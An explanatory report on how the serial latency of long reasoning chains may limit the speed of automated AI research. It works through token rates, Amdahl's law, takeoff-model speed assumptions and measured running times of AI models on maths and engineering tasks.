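# Serial latency of long reasoning chains as a limit on automated research speed

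## What is serial latency, and how could it slow automated research?

Serial latency is the clock time a computation takes because its steps must run one after another. It matters in artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text one small piece at a time, and newer models produce a lot of text before they answer a hard question. More chips let a company run more questions through a model at once, but they do not automatically make any single answer arrive sooner.

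Several forecasts of AI progress depend on the assumption that AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers and do it many times faster than people. How fast these systems could work depends on how they reason, how long the reasoning takes, and what else in a research project has to wait.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of arithmetic and a very large set of numbers, the weights, that training has fixed. It handles text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. One pass through all the layers turns the text so far into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. In this basic method, generating 500 tokens takes 500 passes, which must run one after another because each pass takes the previous pass's token as part of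 its input.

A model can read a long file much faster than it could write one of the same length. Every token of a question or document exists before the first pass begins, so the chips can process the tokens in parallel.

The steps inside each pass are also sequential, because each layer needs the output of the one before it. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, puts the minimum time for any matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip at about 4.5 microseconds, and a large model does many of them in sequence for every token.

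The number of layers is fixed, so one pass gives a hard question no more consecutive steps than an easy one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) discusses this limit for transformers, the standard design of language models, and explains how a model can get around it by writing out its reasoning. Each token of reasoning becomes input to the next pass, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens before its answer has 10,000 consecutive passes instead of one.

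A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out such working at length. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that produce good results. The text the model writes before or between its answers and actions is its reasoning chain. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. According to *Test-time compute*, an online chapter on this period, OpenAI reported that performance improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and "with more time spent thinking". Users saw only a summary of the chain.

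Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares developers to an employer who had been improving staff performance through more years of training and now also gives staff more time for each task. The analogy fits this subject because a fast researcher is supposed to save time on each task.

### Latency and throughput

"Speed" can mean either the token rate, the number of tokens produced per second within one chain, or throughput, the number produced per second across all the chains a system runs at once.

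Throughput can rise without each user getting tokens faster because companies serve many users at once. For each pass, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one reading can serve many users, so the operator handles their requests together in a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works through the simplest case, a single chip and short texts. Up to a certain batch size, adding requests lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down. Beyond that size, each token takes longer and the cost per token stops falling. An operator can thus multiply throughput many times over while each user sees the same token rate, but shrinking the batch below that size doesn't make tokens arrive faster.

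A discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, gives some rough figures ("CoT" means chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). One commenter supposes that a group of 16 chips runs about 100 chains at a time, each at about 100 tokens per second. The group then produces 10,000 tokens per second in total, but a single chain of 10,000 tokens still takes 100 seconds. Ten thousand chips would make 625 such groups and could run 62,500 chains at once, but each 10,000-token chain would still take 100 seconds.

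An operator can shorten each pass by spreading one copy of a model over more chips, but Erdil shows that beyond some number of chips, the delay from sending data between them outweighs the gain.

Whether the other 62,499 chains help depends on the problem. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may need as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

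### How long a task takes

The critical path of a project is the longest run of steps in it that must happen in order. It sets the shortest time in which anyone could finish, however many workers or chips they have. For an AI system at work on a research task, a simple formula gives the duration:

**time for a task = (tokens on the critical path ÷ token rate) + time spent waiting for tools and experiments**

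Waiting time here includes only waits that delay the next step, so an experiment that runs while the model is working on something else adds nothing to it.

Suppose a model writes a reasoning chain of 100,000 tokens. This takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, at 50 tokens per second, and 100 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. Now suppose a project takes twenty such chains, each starting from the conclusion of the one before. The critical path is then 2 million tokens long. If the model must also wait for the result of a one-hour experiment after each chain, the experiments add twenty hours.

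| Work | At 50 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of 100,000 tokens | 33 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Twenty chains in succession | 11 hours 7 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Twenty chains, each followed by a one-hour experiment | 31 hours 7 minutes | 20 hours 33 minutes |

If the twenty chains did not depend on one another, a company with enough chips could run them all at once. At the slower rate, the model would still write 2 million tokens, but it would finish in 33 minutes instead of eleven hours.

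The faster rate in the table is realistic for some models. Erdil cites 2024 figures of about 150 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, and about 400 for the 8-billion-weight version. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives 1,500 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on special hardware from the chip maker Cerebras, and argues that the technology is still far from its physical limits. These rates depend on the model and hardware, and a larger model on ordinary chips may be much slower.

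Human research can have long critical paths too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there were, they could not do it in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, and would probably need several rounds of this. Trammell sees the same structure in AI research, where training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

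### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind all this is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, whose 1967 paper dealt with machines that have many processors. Let *p* be the share of a job that the processors can divide among themselves, and let *N* be their number. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, has to run in sequence. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

**S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)**

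As *N* grows, *p/N* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). For a job that is 90% divisible, the speed-up is 5.3 times with ten processors, 9.2 with a hundred and 9.9 with a thousand, and it can never exceed 10.

The same algebra applies when one part of a job runs faster without being split across more processors. In the last row of the table, thinking takes about 36% of the project's time at the slower token rate, and experiments take the other 64%. A model that writes twenty times as fast would finish the project only 1.5 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would finish just under 1.6 times as fast.

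Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. In his model, the serial part is the human judgment needed to settle questions that the agent cannot answer from its existing knowledge, and adding more agents does not speed this up. He applies the idea to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang thinks the figure is years rather than months because the progress depends on a serial chain of insights that parallel work cannot shorten. His model is deliberately simplified, and his simulations only confirm what follows from its assumptions, so it helps in thinking about the limit but does not measure it. The model also does not cover research that AI does entirely by itself, where the remaining serial parts are the machine's own reasoning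 and its experiments.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. Liang mentions the usual counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is based on the 1988 observation that people with more processors often take on a bigger job instead of finishing the old one sooner. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might likewise pursue far more ideas at once. It would learn more in a year, but the longest chain of dependent work would take as long as before.

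### What a takeoff model is

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast that happens once AI does much of the research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes three camps. One expects improvement to be continuous and visible, another thinks a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, and a third expects basic constraints to limit the pace whatever AI contributes. Serial latency may be one such constraint.

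In these models, better algorithms yield more capable AI from the same computing power, more capable AI does more research, and that research yields better algorithms. A software intelligence explosion is rapid progress from this loop, with AI improving algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even with automated research, the loop can fade if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Their tentative calibration suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

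They start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which the pace of improvement in algorithms is

**pace of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *A* is the efficiency of existing algorithms. A positive β means proportional gains become harder as *A* rises. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

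This is why a takeoff model needs figures for both the speed and the number of AI researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay that compares imaginary AI companies, adjusts for crowding by roughly the equivalent of a λ of 0.3 when a workforce grows from 4,000 to 200,000. At that value, fifty times as many researchers get only about 3.2 times as much done. Making the whole staff fifty times faster helps far more if experiments keep up, because each month then contains fifty months of research, and later work can build on earlier work.

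An error in the assumed speed can distort a forecast more than an equal error in the assumed headcount. Some models specify the speed directly, while others include it in a general measure of research effort. They usually output dates or durations. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will greatly surpass the best people at virtually all mental work.

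### The claim about long chains

Arguments that AI researchers could be very fast often start from the token rate. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter assumes that a person thinks one token per second for eight hours a day and that a large model generates 100 tokens per second around the clock, which makes the model 300 times faster. But the time a task takes also depends on how many tokens it needs. If the model had to write 100 times as many tokens as the person would think, it would still need a third of the person's time.

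Even some people who expect a fast takeoff allow for an effect like this. *Slow corporations* supposes that automated researchers are fifty times faster than people, but acknowledges in a footnote that they could be fewer and slower at first if they use a lot of computing power to answer. It expects their number and speed to rise quickly afterwards. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also argues that rapid growth in the computing power used by each deployed model would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems.

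This report examines a stronger version of that concession, the claim that hard research problems require reasoning chains so long and so hard to split up that automated researchers may work much more slowly than takeoff models assume.

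## How much faster than people do takeoff models assume AI researchers will be?

Most published assumptions fall between 5 and 125 times human speed, and the most common is 30. Some forecasters mean how fast an AI finishes a task, while others mean how fast it thinks, which they usually estimate from its token rate. The speedup on a task is smaller than the speedup in thinking when a model needs more tokens for the task than a person's thinking would take.

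### Finishing tasks and thinking

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. A supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines an important milestone in that process, the "superhuman coder". To reach it, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power, and the agents must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The tasks include setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, applies the same two multiples to the whole job of the best human researcher.

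Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the agents do "not necessarily" write or think 30 times faster. Their definition sets a task speed-up, the time a person needs for a task divided by the time the AI needs. An agent could meet it by thinking 300 times faster than the human coder while using ten times as many tokens, or by thinking ten times faster while using a third as many.

They expect a much smaller gain for research as a whole. They guess that the agents' combined speed, number and skill would make coding about 100 times faster, but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results.

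*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, models what happens after a company deploys ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). The paper defines ASARA as AI that can replace every human researcher at the company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. It multiplies the two numbers to conclude that the company would have 900 times as much cognitive labour.

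That multiplication works only if an AI thinking at 30 times human speed gets as far in one hour as a person would in 30. If "thinking speed" is defined this way, the 900 follows. But then a token rate alone would not show that a system had reached the threshold, because it does not measure how much useful thought each token contains.

Davidson and Houlden stipulate the figure of 30 times human speed as part of their definition of "full automation" rather than measuring it. They define the term because it is vague, since a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones. Drawing on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that a large software intelligence explosion could later take a company from 30,000 systems at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times.

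In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that by 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, assuming that people think at 100 tokens per minute. He expects the AI researchers to work at about five times human speed at first, and thinks a company could raise this to about 100 times by running only a million copies.

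Aschenbrenner also expects automated researchers to find software improvements that make them another 10 or 100 times faster. He cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as a precedent, saying it was about ten times faster than the original GPT-4 while doing about as well on reasoning tests. He wrote this before OpenAI released o1-preview. Since then, reasoning models have commonly spent many more tokens on an answer, which can cancel out the time saved by generating each token faster.

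Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) gives similar figures for a hypothetical model in 2030, which would work at 5 times human speed by default and at 125 times human speed for an operator willing to pay more per unit of work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved to a model with different milestones. In the version that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, an "Automated Coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a "Superhuman AI Researcher" makes all its human researchers obsolete. These definitions specify which people the AI can replace but don't require it to work at any particular multiple of human speed. So a company might reach the coding milestone with a few fast agents or many slow ones, if the work divides well enough.

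Speed still matters in the newer model, but less explicitly. How quickly AI progresses from automating coding to automating the rest of research depends partly on how much automated coding speeds up research, and a shortage of computing power for experiments limits that speedup. The model also gives a large role to "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expect less help from AI before that point. Evidence about token rates did not prompt this change.

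The 2025 definition of a superhuman coder stipulates a speed, so a forecaster who dates the milestone by the AI's skill alone can put it too early. If the first AI that codes as well as the best person is only three times as fast, it does not meet the definition, and the company has to wait for faster chips, a smaller model or shorter reasoning.

### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

*AI 2027* provides the most detailed figures. They appear in the scenario and in a supplement on computing power, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*:

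| Period in 2027 | Copies in the scenario | Speed in the scenario | Copies in Dean's forecast | Token rate in Dean's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March / first quarter | 200,000 | 30 times human | 300,000 | 230 per second |
| June / second quarter | 250,000 | "high", with no multiple | 400,000 | 290 per second |
| September / third quarter | 300,000 | about 50 times human | 500,000 | 360 per second |

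The scenario differs from Dean's figures mainly in having OpenBrain run fewer copies at a higher speed, and the total output is similar. The scenario's chart sets human thinking at ten words per second, so 200,000 copies at 30 times that speed produce 60 million words per second. Dean's 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second produce 69 million tokens per second. For September, the totals are 150 million words and 180 million tokens per second. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but this does not change the comparison much.

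Dean derives the token rates from memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read data from memory. He assumes that the company uses 6% of its computing power to run automated researchers. He also assumes a specialised chip, forecast for 2027, with about 200 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, and initially a model with 10 trillion weights. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or about 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second if communication between chips caused no delay.

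Between these extremes, the company can choose the speed. Dean "naively" speculates that it would value speed and the number of copies about equally, which he says gives an average of around 20 times human speed. He expects 430 tokens per second by the last quarter of 2027, as the company gets more chips and shrinks the model to 2 trillion weights. His quarterly figures give 600,000 copies at that speed by the end of the year, but his summary is more optimistic, with about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

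The calculation also depends on how long the models reason. For the case with 440,000 copies, Dean assumes an average context of 20,000 tokens per copy. A model must store data about all these tokens in fast memory while it writes the next one. Copies with much longer reasoning chains would each need more memory, so the same chips could run fewer of them.

*AI 2027* distinguishes between thinking and finishing tasks less carefully than the definition in *Takeoff Forecast* does. In March of the scenario, 200,000 AI copies form a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, which means four copies per coder. A footnote in the LessWrong version describes the 30 as the copies' thinking speed, but it uses the equivalent of roughly eight copies per coder, which would make only 25,000 coders.

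Suppose that each copy thinks 30 times faster than a person, and each group of four or eight copies finishes its task 30 times faster than a person would. The group can then write four or eight times as many tokens as there are in the person's thinking, but only if the copies work at the same time. The longest chain of dependent steps can contain no more tokens than the person's thinking does. *AI 2027* thus leaves some room for AI to use more tokens than people do, but assumes that the copies can produce the extra tokens in parallel.

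For September 2027, AI 2027 describes a year passing every week inside OpenBrain's workforce of AI copies. This matches a speed of about 50 times human speed, since a year has 52 weeks, but it counts all hours, including those when people don't work. One week of continuous work at 50 times human speed contains 210 forty-hour weeks, or about four years of ordinary employment. A forecaster has to decide whether "30 times faster" already includes nights and weekends, because that alone can change the result by a factor of about four.

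### How fast does a person think?

Estimates of how much faster AI will think than people depend on the assumed speed of human thought. Aschenbrenner assumes 100 tokens per minute, which he calls a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, and suggests that readers consider their internal monologue. *AI 2027* assumes ten words per second. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is about 800 tokens per minute, eight times Aschenbrenner's figure.

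Speaking and reading speeds offer a rough check. People usually talk at about 150 words per minute and read silently at roughly 200 to 300. The table below converts these speeds to tokens and compares them with the speeds of two models, one that writes 50 tokens per second and another that writes 230, Dean's rate for early 2027.

| Human yardstick | Words per minute | Tokens per minute | Model at 50 tokens per second | Model at 230 tokens per second |
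|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per second (a LessWrong commenter's assumption) | 45 | 60 | 50 times human | 230 times |
| *Situational Awareness* | 75 | 100 | 30 times | 138 times |
| Speech | 150 | 200 | 15 times | 69 times |
| Silent reading | 240 | 320 | 9 times | 43 times |
| *AI 2027* | 600 | 800 | 4 times | 17 times |

Aschenbrenner's figure is half the speed of ordinary speech. This may be reasonable for someone working on a hard problem, who often pauses or revisits the same idea, but it seems low for routine work. The figure in *AI 2027* is four times the speed of speech and more than twice that of reading. This is a high estimate of human speed, so it makes the AI's advantage look smaller at any given token rate.

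The headline speeds are hard to compare because they use different baselines for human speed. A speed of 100 times human is about 167 tokens per second on Aschenbrenner's baseline, while 30 times human is about 400 on the baseline in *AI 2027*. The AI with the higher multiple would therefore write less than half as fast.

More data on speech would not settle which measure of human thinking speed is right. Inner speech is often abbreviated, so one word can stand for something that would take a full sentence to explain. People also recognise patterns, picture diagrams and have ideas without using words. Reading speed is also a poor match because it measures how fast a person takes in text, while a token rate measures how fast a model writes it.

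Like a person's words, a model's tokens leave out some of its thinking, because the text doesn't show the computation within each forward pass. A human word and a model's token may therefore represent very different amounts of progress on a problem, and the only way to compare them is to count how many of each it takes to finish the same task.

### From token rate to task speed-up

The conversion needs four quantities. Let *r*ₕ be the rate at which a person thinks, in tokens, and *r*ₘ the model's token rate. Let *n*ₕ be the number of tokens the person thinks while doing a task, and *n*ₘ the number the model has to write, one after another, to do the same task equally well. If neither has to wait for anything else, the person takes *n*ₕ/*r*ₕ and the model takes *n*ₘ/*r*ₘ. Dividing the person's time by the model's gives

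**task speed-up = (*n*ₕ/*r*ₕ) ÷ (*n*ₘ/*r*ₘ) = (*r*ₘ/*r*ₕ) ÷ (*n*ₘ/*n*ₕ)**

or, in words,

**task speed-up = token-rate ratio ÷ token-count ratio**

The token-rate ratio is the model's token rate divided by the person's. The token-count ratio is the number of tokens the model uses on the task divided by the number in the person's thinking.

A model that writes 50 tokens per second, or 3,000 per minute, has a token-rate ratio of 30 compared with a person who thinks 100 tokens per minute. If a problem takes the person an hour, or 6,000 tokens of thought, and the model uses 100,000 tokens on it, the token-count ratio is 16.7. The task speed-up is then 30 divided by 16.7, or 1.8, so the model finishes the problem in 33 minutes.

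If a person thinks at 800 tokens per minute, as *AI 2027* assumes, the same model generates tokens only 3.75 times as fast. But the person then thinks 48,000 tokens in the hour, so the ratio of the model's tokens to the person's falls to 2.1, and the model again completes the task 1.8 times as fast.

The human yardstick always cancels out like this. The number of tokens a person thinks is just their thinking rate multiplied by the time they take, so a higher rate changes both ratios by the same factor. With *T*ₕ for the person's time, the formula reduces to

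**task speed-up = *T*ₕ × *r*ₘ ÷ *n*ₘ**

A forecaster can measure all three quantities by timing a person on a task, then recording how many tokens a model needs for it and how fast the model writes them. The assumed speed of human thinking affects a forecast only if the forecaster skips the token count and treats the ratio of model to human token rates as the task speed-up. This assumes that the model and the person need the same number of tokens, so an eightfold disagreement about the speed of human thinking becomes an eightfold disagreement about the speed of research.

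The reduced formula also gives a way to test the assumption that a model will be 30 times as fast as a person. At that speed, it must finish a task that takes a person an hour in two minutes, and its token rate determines how much it can write in that time.

| Token rate | Time to write 100,000 tokens | Task speed-up if an hour's task needs 100,000 tokens | Most tokens allowed for a speed-up of 30 |
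|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per second | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 1.8 | 6,000 |
| 230 per second | 7 minutes 15 seconds | 8.3 | 27,600 |
| 400 per second | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 14.4 | 48,000 |
| 1,000 per second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 36 | 120,000 |

A model running at Dean's rate for early 2027 could therefore be a superhuman coder if it needed fewer than about 28,000 consecutive tokens for each hour of the top coder's work. If it needed 100,000, it would be about eight times as fast as the coder, which is still a large advantage but well below what the definition requires.

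The limit is stricter in practice, because the two minutes also have to cover time spent waiting for code to run and any failed attempts that force the agent to start again. But only tokens on the critical path use up the time, so an agent that hands half of its work to a second copy can write more tokens in total and still finish within two minutes.

*AI 2027* describes another way around the limit. In its scenario, by March 2027, models no longer reason only in text. They use "neuralese", in which a model feeds its internal vectors (long lists of numbers) back into its early layers instead of first reducing them to a token. *AI 2027* suggests this could carry more than 1,000 times as much information from one step to the next. A model that could use this well might solve a problem in far fewer steps, so speed estimates based on token counts from models that reason in text would be too low.

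When the scenario was published, its authors knew of no leading company that used the method in its best models, and they guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. Even with this method, the steps would still have to run one after another.

### Is a model that needs more tokens fast or slow?

In 2024, commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disagreed about how to describe a model that needs more tokens for harder tasks.

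One answer is that the model is fast but less skilled. On this view, its speed is the rate at which it takes steps, and the number of steps it needs reflects its ability. Similarly, when a quick-witted beginner takes all day over a problem that an expert solves in ten minutes, people would usually blame inexperience rather than a slow brain. The distinction helps with forecasting because ability and token rate can improve separately. For example, better training might teach a model to avoid dead ends and reach the answer in fewer steps on the same hardware.

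*AI 2027* relies on this kind of improvement. OpenBrain lets its model think for a long time about a problem, or runs many copies on it, and then trains the model to reach the same result with less work. Repeating this gradually reduces long chains of reasoning to single steps. If this works on research problems, the token-count ratio for a given problem should fall over time.

The other answer is that the model is slow, because speed only matters as the time it takes to get something done. Tokens per second is then a poor measure. A model with a higher token rate can take longer to produce a proof or a working program if it makes less progress with each token, much as a processor with a higher clock speed can be slower than one that does more in each cycle.

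The second answer is the relevant one for the speed of automated research, because takeoff models use speed to work out how much research fits into a month, and that depends on finished tasks. But the first answer explains why a slow model's successor may be faster. If a successor to the model in the example needed 10,000 tokens for the same problem instead of 100,000, its task speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 18 at the same 50 tokens per second. If the laboratory then gave the successor harder problems that took ten times as many tokens for each hour of human work, the speed-up would fall back to 1.8.

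## How long do reasoning models take over hard problems and research tasks?

A reasoning model may spend less than a minute on a competition maths problem, but one of OpenAI's models worked for 84 hours on an open research problem. Few testers publish how long both a person and a model took on the same task. In the published comparisons, the model is usually several times faster on tasks it completes, and in one case at Anthropic it was about ten times faster. These speedups are well below the 30 times that Kokotajlo and Lifland require of a superhuman coder, though most of these comparisons are rough.

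### How many tokens a problem takes

Training models to reason made their answers much longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, wrote two to three times as many tokens on benchmarks as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Together, these changes made answers 20 to 60 times as long, so at the same token rate, a ten-second answer would take three to ten minutes. In a newsletter, Epoch AI also listed growing response length as a general trend among language models.

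The length of a reasoning chain also depends on an effort setting that the user controls. OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss models, released in 2025, at low, medium and high effort on questions from a mathematics competition and a test of PhD-level science. Higher effort produced longer chains and higher accuracy. The axis for the combined length of chain and answer in OpenAI's plot is marked from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds and 32,000 take almost 11 minutes.

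Newer models can match an older model's score with far fewer tokens. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of Epoch AI data, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 matched the score with 5 million. Both figures are totals for the whole test, so they do not give the length of any single chain. One model also ran at high effort and the other at low effort, and a single pair of models does not establish a trend. Still, a nearly ninefold reduction is large enough to change an estimate of research speed.

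But people tend to use better models on harder problems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on one maths benchmark and 3.2 on another. It also reports that the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 per year, because the models were bigger and reasoned more. Price is only a loose guide to chain length, since a bigger model also costs more per token.

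Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on unsolved maths problems in which each attempt can use up to a million output tokens. The model condenses its earlier work when the text becomes too long. Generating a million tokens takes over five and a half hours at 50 tokens per second, or 72 minutes at the 230 per second that Dean forecast for early 2027.

Outsiders often cannot count a commercial model's reasoning tokens accurately. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found signs that OpenAI and Claude models showed users only a summary of their reasoning. It also found that the token counts some models returned were often unreliable. Measured response time can therefore be better evidence of a model's speed than a token count.

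### Running times on open mathematical problems

Some of the most detailed running times come from tests on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof.

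Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could run commands, check its Lean code, use algebra software, search an offline library of 476,000 papers and delegate work to subagents.

Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It settled two conjectures within the budget, in 15 and 16 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures, some of them repeatedly:

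| Problem number | Successful attempts | Working time of each solution | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8, 9, 16 and 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |

The median solution took about 15 and a half hours. Astra took longer on the problems it found harder. Every solution to the two problems it always solved took less than 20 hours, and every solution to the other three took 20 hours or more.

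Times also varied widely on the same problem. Some of this variation may come from differences in the arguments, since Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct ones. But they consider the two solutions to problem 1 essentially the same, and one took three times as long as the other. A forecaster who sees only one successful run could easily misjudge how long the next will take.

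The failed attempts ran out of money before they ran out of time. Astra's successful runs cost about $16 per hour on average, so the intended limit of $300 per attempt would pay for roughly 19 hours. The failed attempts accidentally spent more, $545 to $572 each, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the testers used an older model's prices instead. At the same hourly cost, even that would last only about 35 hours. These failures therefore don't show what Astra could have done with the full 72 hours.

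The running times include translating the proof into Lean, which most mathematicians never do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from another Erdős problem. An OpenAI model's written proof filled 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Astra might have finished sooner if an ordinary written proof had been enough.

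AI companies have announced more impressive proofs, but Epoch AI notes that they have disclosed little about the experiments that produced them. The results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, but these counts don't show how long the model worked on each proof.

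### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how AI agents handle long tasks is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR reports it in minutes and hours, but it does not measure how long the agents run.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collected 170 tasks, timed skilled people attempting them, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fitted a curve that estimates the chance of success on a task from the time a person needs to complete it. The model's 50% time horizon is the completion time for a person at which that chance falls to 50%.

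Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. As METR (2026) explained, this means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person that long, not that it can work alone for almost five hours. Its horizon would be the same whether it finished the task in 20 minutes or two days.

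Even AI companies can blur the distinction between how long a model works and how long its tasks take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". The 16 hours are how long the tasks take a person. Anthropic describes the measure correctly elsewhere in the article.

A model's running time on a task is the task's horizon length divided by the model's speed-up over a person. If a model works five times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person 16 hours takes the model 3 hours 12 minutes. At 30 times human speed, it takes 32 minutes. The speed-up can't be worked out from the horizon alone. Anthropic says that horizons have been doubling about every four months, which means that models can complete longer tasks, but their speed could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

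METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time an agent takes on a two-hour task varies with the model, the task and the set-up, but that agents are typically "several times faster" than people.

### People and machines on the same task

An AI's speed advantage can disappear on longer work. In a 2024 METR study, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents with 61 human experts on RE-Bench, their set of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, people did slightly better. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, people scored twice as high as the agents.

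The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time. Agents and people scored about the same at eight hours, so the task speed-up at that score was about one. It was below one for the scores people reached in 32 hours, because the agents still scored lower after the same amount of time.

Anthropic tests each new model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

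The 52 measures how much faster the code runs. Anthropic does not say how long Claude took to do the work, and it warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Still, on this kind of task, the newer model achieves far more than a person does in a working day, whereas the agents in RE-Bench had lost their lead by then.

Anthropic describes a debugging job in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days, which is a task speed-up of between 8 and 12 if a working day is eight hours. However, nobody timed a person on the same problem, and this is a success that Anthropic chose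 to publicise.

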